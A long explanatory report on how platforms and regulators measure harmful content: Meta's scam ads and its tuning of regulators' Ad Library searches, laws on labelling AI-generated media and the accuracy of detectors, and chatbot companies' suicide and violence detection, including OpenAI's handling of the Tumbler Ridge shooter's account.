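Meta's work on Chinese advertisers is perhaps the best evidence that it could have done more to stop scam ads. In 2024 it created a team to deal with these advertisers, and the share of its Chinese revenue from scams and other banned ads fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

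The most widely quoted and most disputed figure is Meta's projection that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it contained many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, but he declined to provide it. Overcounting is plausible, since any broad method of identifying suspicious ads will catch some honest ones.

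Meta's definition of a scam may also have been too narrow. In autumn 2024 Singapore's police sent the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules and that the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The rest included fake concert tickets and job offers from people posing as large technology firms. A detector trained on Meta's rules would miss many of these scams even if it applied the rules correctly.

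### Do falling user reports show fewer scams?

Stone's main evidence of progress was that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide in 18 months. He added that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads between January and early November 2025. The removals show effort, but they would also rise if scammers posted more ads. The fall in reports is better evidence because the reports come from users, not from Meta's software.

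Reports can also fall because people give up on reporting. In 2023 staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. They concerned messages, not ads, but someone whose report about a message goes unanswered may not bother to report an ad. Victims of the most convincing scams also don't report them until they realise that the money is gone, possibly months later.

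Rob Leathern, who used to run business integrity at Facebook, said that outsiders have little insight into what the company does about fraudulent ads (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Independently checking a random sample of the ads users see would settle much of the argument, as a similar check would for wrongful removals.

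### How Meta cleaned up the searches regulators ran

In 2024 Japanese officials were angry about the many fraudulent investment ads and fake celebrity endorsements on Meta's platforms. They tried to measure the problem by searching the company's Ad Library, a public database of the ads it is running. Meta feared that they would make it verify the identity of every advertiser, and its staff realised that these searches had become a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams.

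Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most often to find fraudulent ads in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and they found none in the last four days of the campaign. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a legislator from the governing party, told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule, though nobody has established that the cleaner search results were the reason.

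Meta's staff said the aim was to manage the "prevalence perception" of scams and make them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that the work was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He said fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform.

The removals did protect people from those ads. But Stone's argument holds only if the searches give a fair sample of all the ads, and they stop doing so once the company uses them to choose what to delete. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads and the regulator's usual searches find 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, the same searches will find none, although the total has fallen by only 5%. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and it can happen even if the company reports no false numbers.

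Meta later used the method elsewhere. Its staff compiled lists of keywords for different countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for", and included the tactic in a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators. They also made library searches show only active ads by default, so that scams Meta had already blocked no longer appeared. Meta's systems also began rechecking every ad that a search returned. This catches some scams that the first check missed, but it also means that an official's search can lead to the removal of scams the official is trying to measure.

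A regulator can avoid much of this by changing its search terms without warning. It could also demand a random sample of the ads people saw, weighted by how often each one appeared. The company would then have to reduce scams everywhere to be sure of improving the result.

### Taiwan's fines for each advertisement

Japan was considering a requirement to verify all advertisers, the measure Meta most wanted to avoid. Buying ads on Facebook often takes only an account. Opening one requires an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that Meta may not check, so a banned scammer can return with a new account the same day. Verifying identities makes a ban harder to escape, which can help even if the detector gets no better at recognising scams.

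Meta's staff estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could lose the company up to 4.8% of its revenue, or nearly $8 billion at the 2024 level. The company decided to adopt universal verification only where the law required it, which staff described as "reactive only". Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet", and that advertisers Meta considers verified already supply 70% of its revenue. Verification does have limits. Consultants hired by Meta found that fraudulent Chinese advertisers used fake or stolen accounts and generated false documents with AI tools.

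A 2023 law in Taiwan required platforms to verify people who advertised financial products. Dissatisfied with Meta's response, the government extended the requirement to all advertisers in 2024 and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Even if the authorities found only one such ad in 100, the fines would average $1,800 per ad. Meta hurried to comply after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than paying them.

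Taiwan's government built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and set up a portal where the public could report fraud, so it could measure the results without relying on Meta. The Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that investment scam ads had fallen by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%. It fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations.

These declines are the ministry's own figures, and several measures were in force at once. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it, which included Singapore. The two results may differ because they cover different kinds of scam and different periods. The scanner, the public reports and the fines may also have achieved much that identity checks alone would not. Neither figure measures how many honest advertisers gave up because they couldn't or wouldn't complete the checks.

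Part of the improvement in Taiwan also came from scam ads moving to other countries. Many scammers target several countries with the same ad, so when Meta blocked an ad in Taiwan, its algorithms showed it more often in the other countries. Meta staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move there too. Meta therefore recovered much of the revenue it lost in Taiwan, and a regulator that looked only at its own country would overestimate how much fraud the rule had prevented.

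### Singapore's list of protected faces

Singapore first focused on scams that use a politician's face or voice to make an offer look trustworthy. Cases of officials being impersonated through any channel almost tripled to 1,762 in the first half of 2025, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore orders Meta to act against Facebook scams impersonating officials*. In September the police ordered Meta to use stronger facial recognition on Facebook to protect senior office holders, and to prioritise reports from Singaporean users. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is S$1 million, which Meta takes in worldwide within a few minutes. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) lists this fine and a further S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after a conviction.

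Facial recognition has a similar weakness to hash matching, because it protects only the people on its list. The police soon saw fewer scams impersonating the listed politicians, but scammers switched to people the order didn't cover. A second order followed in January 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). It added other office holders and people the police considered at high risk, and gave Meta until the end of June to protect all "notable" Facebook users in Singapore.

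Scammers had alternatives even then. In October the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Fake Advertisements Of AI-Generated Police Officers* (2026) warned of Facebook ads in which AI-generated officers offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. If software invented an officer's face, facial recognition may have no real person to match it to. The force's *Police Advisory On Investment Scams Involving Impersonation Of Popular Investors On Facebook* (2026), issued the same month, concerned the kind of well-known people the second order might have been expected to protect. Some of those investors may not have been on Meta's list, so the advisory doesn't show that the software had failed.

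Scam cases in Singapore fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026 and losses by 17.9%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. The police partly credit the orders, along with several other measures. These totals cover every kind of scam, so they don't separately measure the effect of facial recognition on Facebook.

The authorities also depended on Meta for some of their evidence. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive* (2025), the minister told Parliament that the police would assess compliance after Meta submitted its documentation. Such documents can show that a company has installed the software, but they are weaker evidence of how many fake ads the software misses.

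The police have been more useful as a source of information about new tactics. They alerted Meta to "shell pages", which scammers create and leave empty for months so that they no longer trigger the checks on new accounts. Sun (2026) reports in *3.6m ‘shell pages’ on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams* that Meta acted against 3.64 million of them in July. Meta's checks had missed a large number of these pages, and it found out how many only after outsiders had described the pattern. Meta also said that it had detected 94% of the scam ads it removed in 2026 before users reported them. Like Facebook's 99% figure for terrorist propaganda, this leaves out anything that nobody caught.

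Singapore is moving closer to Taiwan's approach. *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code* (Chee, 2026) reports that by 31 January 2027, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must check advertisers' identities against government-issued records and block ads from unlicensed financial firms. Facebook accounted for about 18% of the country's scam cases in 2025. Unlike the facial recognition orders, this rule doesn't depend on guessing whom scammers will impersonate next.

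### The European Commission's finding

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), describes millions of deceptive ads that users in the EU saw billions of times. The investigation began in April 2024, before Reuters published the documents.

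The Commission criticised both Meta's assessment of the risk and its response. It considered that Meta had not properly examined tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos of public figures who seem to have grown rich from an investment. It also said that the risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual assessments, and that the company had not learned from them. In the Commission's view, Meta had also failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and had given users inadequate tools to report them. If the reporting tools were inadequate, the fall in user reports is weaker evidence of progress than Meta suggests, at least in Europe.

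The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for instance by verifying advertisers, to exchange warnings with banks, and to improve training for the people who review ads. It did not propose a maximum error rate or a lower threshold for bans. Meta could therefore verify every advertiser and still keep those it thinks are 90% likely to be frauds, although the Commission could object that this did not reduce the risk effectively.

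If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be more than $12 billion. That exceeds both the $1 billion in penalties the company once expected and the $7 billion a year that staff estimated it earned from the most obviously fraudulent ads. The actual fine could be much smaller. Before the Commission decides, Meta can examine its file and reply in writing.

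Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year. According to Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026), Meta spokesman Thomas Richards said the company uses "advertiser verification, specialist investigators and advanced AI" against the criminals. The removal totals don't cover the ads that stayed up, which were the subject of the Commission's complaint, and Meta did not say how many of the advertisers flagged as suspicious by its software were still buying ads.

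## Laws that require platforms to detect and label AI-generated content

Some of the scam ads in the Commission's case against Meta used AI-generated videos of public figures. To help viewers recognise such videos, several governments have passed laws that require labels or hidden marks on realistic AI-generated content. Most of this content is lawful, so the detector only has to establish the fact of whether AI made it, rather than judge whether it breaks a rule. However, the file often contains no reliable evidence either way.

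### What each law requires

India has the most demanding rules for platforms. An amendment to the country's IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, covers audio, images and video that a computer has created or altered so that people would probably mistake them for a real person or event. According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a summary on an Indian government information portal, before publishing a post, large social media platforms must ask the user whether the content is synthetic, check the answer with "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", and add a prominent label if either the user or the check indicates that it is. These duties apply to platforms with more than five million users, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). Film special effects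 and photos that a phone's camera app retouches automatically are exempt.

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing content, whether or not AI made it. Platforms now have three hours to obey an order from a court or government agency, and two hours to act on a user's complaint about nudity or impersonation. *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), by the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes a further duty. Services that help people create or share synthetic content must use automated measures to stop synthetic content that violates any Indian law, which in practice means filtering it before publication.

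Indian law normally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A platform can lose this protection if it knowingly fails to act on synthetic content, but under the rules it doesn't lose it by removing content, even with automated tools. In the threshold formula, this means a large penalty for a miss and almost none for a wrongful removal. The word "knowingly" should protect a platform acting in good faith whose detector misses a fake. But a stored score that the platform ignored might later be treated as evidence that it knew, just as an alert can be used against a bank.

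China's measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* explains that a platform distributing the content chooses the label based on the evidence it has. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform labels it AI-generated. If the metadata has no such mark but the user says the content is AI-generated, the platform labels it "possible". If there is no metadata mark or user declaration, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other signs of generation, it labels the content "suspected". The platform also writes its conclusion into the file's metadata, where the next platform can read it.

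These categories indicate what kind of evidence the platform had but not how strong it was. A video whose uploader says it is AI-generated is labeled only "possible", though few people would say so falsely. The "suspected" label can be based on anything from a generator's logo in the corner of the picture to a classifier's estimate.

California avoids such guesses by requiring platforms to look for provenance data, meaning information in a file about its origin and history. The requirement, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), takes effect on 1 January 2027 for platforms with more than two million monthly users. They must show users the data they find and must not knowingly remove it. The duty covers only data in a widely adopted standard format, and a platform need not investigate a file that has none. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and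 each day counts separately. If courts counted one violation a day, a platform that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for the largest companies.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act puts the duties on the companies that make AI generators and the people who use them, rather than on platforms. The companies must mark AI output in a form that software can read, and people who use AI to create deepfakes must disclose it. The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

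| | Must platforms look for AI content? | In force |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, using metadata, users' declarations and other signs | 1 September 2025 |
| India | Yes, by checking users' declarations | 20 February 2026 |
| EU (Article 50) | No, the duties fall on AI companies and people who create deepfakes | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems |
| California | Only for provenance data in a standard format | 1 January 2027 for platforms |

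### Provenance data, watermarks and classifiers

The most informative evidence is provenance data. The leading standard, Content Credentials, comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Under this standard, a generator attaches a cryptographically signed record of which tool made the file, and software can later check whether anyone has altered the record. Editing programs can add their own entries. A platform that finds a valid record doesn't have to infer how the file was made. But the record is attached to the picture, not part of it, so a platform can lose it just by compressing or converting an upload, which leaves a file that looks the same as one that never had a record.

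Metadata helps only if other companies can read it. India requires permanent metadata "to the extent technically feasible" but doesn't name a standard, and WITNESS warns that each platform may invent its own. The required identifier points to the platform's computer system but doesn't record what the AI did to the content.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound. It can survive some processing that would discard metadata, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, describes the technology as still in its infancy and watermarks as easily lost. The committee adds that people can watermark authentic material to make it look fake. A detector can identify output only from generators that add the watermark it looks for, so a negative result can't show that a picture is genuine.

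Companies have struggled to detect even the output of their own AI generators. In August 2026, WITNESS and Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for public detection tools at 13 companies with AI generators. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven didn't appear to have one. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

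When a file has no usable mark, the platform needs a classifier to recognise traces that generators leave, such as unnatural textures. A new generator may leave different traces, so the classifier can become less accurate until its developer retrains it. WITNESS tested detectors in its TRIED benchmark and found inconsistent results across file types and contexts, with significant numbers of false positives and false negatives.

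Text detectors seem to have deteriorated in this way. MPG ONE's *AI Detector Accuracy in 2026* (2026) retested three popular ones in July on writing from current models. Originality.ai, the most accurate, fell from 96% to between 88% and 90% on clearly AI-written text, and it had begun to flag some human writing. GPTZero scored 79% to 85%, and JustDone about 60%. The exact figures deserve little weight because this was a website's own test, and they don't apply to images or video. The Indian rules don't cover text.

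### How often platforms miss AI content

Indicator ran the first large audit of platforms' labels in 2025, when labelling was still mostly voluntary. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

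Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), a summary by a standards body for the news industry. The content they failed to label must therefore all have come from Google's or Meta's tools. Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai website, so other platforms had none to read. The device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared.

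The audits probably overstate how well platforms label AI-generated content, because Indicator used well-known generators whose makers had promised to mark their output, and people who want to deceive are more likely to choose a tool that adds no mark. But many of the failures had little to do with the difficulty of recognising AI. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the provenance data but sometimes use it only internally. A law can correct that without any advance in detection, and California's rules for platforms are aimed at this problem.

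### Real photographs with AI labels

Indicator posted only AI-generated material, so its audits don't measure how often platforms label genuine pictures as AI. Platforms do make this mistake. In 2024, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on real photos, according to SocialPilot's *How LinkedIn, Instagram, YouTube, and TikTok Are Downranking AI Slop*. The new label is less accusatory but also less informative.

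One difficulty is deciding what should count as AI-generated. A photo still shows a real event after the photographer uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust. California's latest amendment, SB 1000, exempts "minor modifications" such as cropping, resizing and colour changes from its marking requirement (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). India has similar exemptions. WITNESS would prefer a record of what AI and people each contributed.

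An accurate label can also mislead. People with conditions such as ALS, which can take away the ability to speak, may use an AI voice to say their own words. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, objected that a label would present their speech as synthetic and might reveal their disability. California has given systems designed mainly as assistive technology an exemption until 2029.

Classifiers also produce false positives. AI-generated content is far more common than child abuse images, so at the same error rates a smaller share of flags will be false, but that share can still be large. As a hypothetical example, suppose users upload a million realistic images, of which 100,000 are AI-generated, and a classifier detects 90% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It will label 90,000 images correctly and 45,000 wrongly, so one label in three will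 be false.

Labeling a post, like excluding it from children's recommendation feeds in Britain, is usually mild enough for platforms to do on weaker evidence. The exception is footage that matters only because it is real. If a platform labels a genuine video of police violence as AI-generated, the police have an excuse to dismiss the video. WITNESS objects that India's rules give users no right to be told about such a mistake or to challenge it.

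### What a missing label suggests

Labels can also make the fakes that a detector misses more believable. Viewers who expect a platform to label AI content may assume that an unlabelled video is genuine.

The size of the problem depends on how many fakes the platform misses. If b is the share of posts that are AI-generated and r is the share of those that the platform labels, then, ignoring false labels,

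share of unlabelled posts that are AI-generated = b × (1 − r) / (b × (1 − r) + 1 − b)

The table assumes that 20% of realistic posts are AI-generated.

| AI-generated posts that get a label | Unlabelled posts that are AI-generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 33% | 14% |
| 67% | 8% |
| 95% | 1% |

If a platform caught 33% of AI-generated posts, the rate Indicator measured in 2025, one unlabelled post in seven would be AI-generated. A viewer who assumed it caught 95% would expect about one in eighty. The table shows what viewers could reasonably conclude, but real viewers may be more suspicious or may not notice labels at all.

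Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's SB 1000, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. The final law no longer requires AI companies to offer users a visible label, though they must still embed a hidden one. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, opposed this change, arguing that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from.

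Marking genuine pictures might help more. From 2028, new cameras and phones sold in California must by default embed a record of the device and the time in each picture, where technically feasible. Platforms could then tell pictures with a camera's record from those with a generator's, and viewers could learn to treat the origin of all others as unknown, including every old photograph and the many recent ones that had lost their records.

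### How governments answer the accuracy objection

The basic argument for labels is that they inform people and let them make up their own minds, without silencing anyone. India's top IT official, S. Krishnan, said of the draft rules in October 2025, "We are not saying don't put it up", according to India TV's *Govt not asking creators to restrict AI content, only to label it* (2025). A label can also appear from the moment of upload, whereas a fact-check takes time. In 2023 a fake recording of a Slovak candidate apparently boasting about rigging the election spread days before the vote.

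Companies have also not solved a coordination problem voluntarily. An AI company gains little from marking its output if platforms ignore the marks, and platforms have little reason to read marks that few generators add. California and China have rules for both sides, which give each a reason to do its part.

On accuracy, an Indian official argued that large platforms already have sophisticated detection tools and that the rules only require what they are already doing, LexisNexis reports. Krishnan likewise said the companies concerned have the technical know-how, according to Outlook Business' *AI Labelling Rules Nearing Finalisation*. The rules also require only reasonable measures, so a platform doesn't break them each time its detector is wrong.

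This is a fair answer for files that still have readable marks, since three platforms labelled every OpenAI item in the March audit. It is a poor answer for unmarked files, which are the most likely to come from people who want to deceive. Platforms have to rely on classifiers for those files, and the official's assurance doesn't establish how accurate classifiers are. Krishnan's promise that the government only wanted labels also doesn't cover the final rules, which added the filtering duty after the public consultation had ended.

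### India since the deadlines took effect

More lawful content appears to have disappeared in India since February, but little of it can be traced to AI detectors. Prateek Waghre, a researcher at the Tech Global Institute, told DW that blocking requests had increased since late February. By April, X and Meta had withheld posts and accounts of popular satirists, independent journalists and an opposition legislator, according to OPB's *India cracks down on satirists* (2026). The companies told users they were acting on legal requests from the Indian authorities. A person or agency had chosen those targets, so the removals weren't detector errors. The three-hour deadline still matters because it leaves a company hardly any time to question an order.

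Outsiders can't count the orders because they are secret. Surya (2026), in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover*, reports trying to learn more through freedom-of-information requests. A request about notices sent through Sahyog, a government portal for takedown orders, went unanswered, and only one police station replied to questions sent to the Delhi police. Without such records, outsiders can't tell which posts officials ordered removed and which a platform's software blocked. There is even less evidence about the deepfakes that platforms have missed in India.

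A court may soon obtain some of this information. On 25 November Manu Jain, who runs social media for the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, petitioned the Delhi High Court to strike down a central part of the automated blocking rules. He names two ministries and Meta in the petition, and calls Meta's systems "an instrument for the suppression of lawful political expression". In *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, Sinha (2026) attributes a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms to the mandate. Jain and Sinha are both arguing against the rules, and a rise in restrictions doesn't show how many were mistakes. To determine that, the court would need Meta's records of what triggered each restriction.

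## Chatbot companies that scan their users' conversations

A chatbot company that scans conversations for danger has to judge what a user might do next, while a platform labeling AI-generated videos only has to determine how they were made. Most people who write about death or violence do not go on to harm anyone. New York and California now require some chatbot companies to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Canada is considering a broader law after a ChatGPT user committed a mass shooting. OpenAI had flagged and closed the user's account months earlier but had not told the police.

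### What the laws leave to the company

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, bars anyone from offering an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). When the company detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law defines self-harm but doesn't explain what counts as an "expression" of it or which efforts are reasonable, so the company has to decide. If it decides wrongly, the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*.

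California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, which may well include general assistants like ChatGPT as well as apps sold as virtual friends. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt. A company must maintain a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish the details. If a user expresses suicidal ideation, the company must show them a notice with a hotline or crisis text line. It must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law doesn't define. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

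From July 2027, companies must report each year how many of these notices they issued. An earlier draft of the bill would have required regular third-party audits and data on how often users expressed suicidal ideation or chatbots prompted it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. According to a further analysis for the California Legislature, later amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters.

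The number of notices will be hard to interpret. It will rise if more users are in distress, but also if the company gains customers or lowers its threshold for showing a notice. Readers also can't tell from it how many suicidal users saw no notice. The law limits the annual report to a short list of items that doesn't include an error rate, though a company could publish one elsewhere.

The European Union has taken a more general approach. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot to fall under the Digital Services Act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to begin assessing and reducing the systemic risks of its service (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*), including risks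 to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being (CyberInsider). The Act doesn't prescribe a way to detect suicidal users, so OpenAI will choose its own measures, and the Commission can object if it finds them inadequate, as it did with Meta's measures against scam ads.

### From a flag to a hotline or the police

OpenAI has described two processes, one for users in distress and one for users who might hurt somebody else.

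When a user shows signs of distress, software responds within the conversation. OpenAI trains its models to recognise signs of suicidal thinking and direct the user to a crisis hotline. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI also began moving some sensitive conversations to its slower "reasoning" models, which the company says apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

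OpenAI uses human reviewers to assess suspected violence. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained how the company handled the account of the future Tumbler Ridge shooter. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then decided whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI can close an account without referring it to the police. A separate system looks for banned users who return with new accounts.

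A false alarm does far more damage when it leads to a police visit than when it displays a hotline number. A novelist who sees the number while working on a suicide scene loses a few seconds. A police visit can be frightening, and even dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. It therefore makes sense to show the hotline on fairly weak evidence and to require much stronger evidence before calling the police.

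### One user in 667

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a group that partly overlaps with the first.

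OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives". It compared the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it didn't publish its detector's precision or recall. The table shows how much these figures matter. It assumes that 1.2 million of 800 million users show these signs, and that a hypothetical detector finds 90% of them.

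| Other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,080,000 | 7,988,000 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,080,000 | 798,800 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1,080,000 | 79,880 | 93% |

Even the results in the first row might be acceptable if a flag only displays a hotline number, but they would be disastrous if each flag sent an officer to someone's home. In all three rows, the detector misses 120,000 people a week.

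The 0.15% may itself be affected by such errors. Suppose OpenAI arrived at it by counting flags, with software that caught 90% of the relevant users and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest. If b is the true share, then

0.9 × b + 0.001 × (1 − b) = 0.0015

which gives a b of about 0.056%, or 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it corrected for this. It does warn that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly change the numbers, and that its estimates may change materially. The figure also can't include people who are planning suicide and never mention it to ChatGPT.

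### What OpenAI's 91% measures

In the same announcement, OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 model as 91% compliant with the behaviour it wanted on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. These scores measure how well the models replied in conversations OpenAI had already selected, not how many suicidal users the detector would find among hundreds of millions of others.

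The test is also deliberately hard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental health tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. ChatGPT probably fails in fewer than 9% of real conversations about suicide, but nobody can calculate the actual rate from this test.

The 91% figure comes from OpenAI's own automated evaluations. The company also asked psychiatrists and psychologists from its network of clinicians to review more than 1,800 replies. In a sample of 630 replies on self-harm and suicide, they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. This is better evidence than the automated score because experts judged the replies, although OpenAI recruited the experts and set the task.

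The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time. When experts disagree on about one reply in four, a model's score depends partly on which expert wrote the marking scheme. The improvement from 77% to 91% is probably too large for this disagreement to explain, but a difference of two or three points between two companies' chatbots would mean very little. The clinicians were also rating the chatbot's replies, which is different from judging whether the user was in danger.

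Measuring detection would require independent clinicians to label ordinary conversations without knowing what the software had decided. OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, so the sample would have to be very large or weighted towards suspicious conversations, as with posts that platforms leave online. The clinicians would also read some of the most private things people write, which is a serious objection to giving outsiders the sample unless the users have agreed or the text has been thoroughly anonymised.

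### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then shot herself. The dead included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company's automated systems had flagged her conversations several times, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a briefing by two McGill University researchers for the Canadian government. Employees debated whether to alert the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the internal threshold. According to O'Leary's letter, this was because OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent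 planning".

A more sensitive detector would not have changed that decision. The software had found the account, and human reviewers had considered it bad enough to close. But the referral rule required evidence that the conversations evidently didn't contain. OpenAI has since made the rule more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would report the June 2025 account to the police.

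Detection did fail later, when the system for catching banned users missed the shooter's second ChatGPT account. OpenAI found that account only after her name became public. Any company that closes an account without telling anyone loses track of the user, who can carry on elsewhere or sign up again.

OpenAI may have relaxed the rule before the attack, since O'Leary wrote in late February that it had begun refining the new criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If it did, reviewing the accounts it had already banned for violence could have led it to report this one to the police in time. US Bank found many overdue reports when it reviewed old transactions in this way. The minister, Evan Solomon, later said that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under its new standards. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a spokesperson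 did not specifically confirm this to the publication. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Solomon also said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him reassessments were already under way.

A fair judgement of whether the old threshold was too high would need more than one terrible case. It would also need the number of other users who wrote similar things and hurt nobody, which O'Leary's letter doesn't provide. It is also uncertain what the police could have done with a referral in June, eight months before the attack and with no stated plan.

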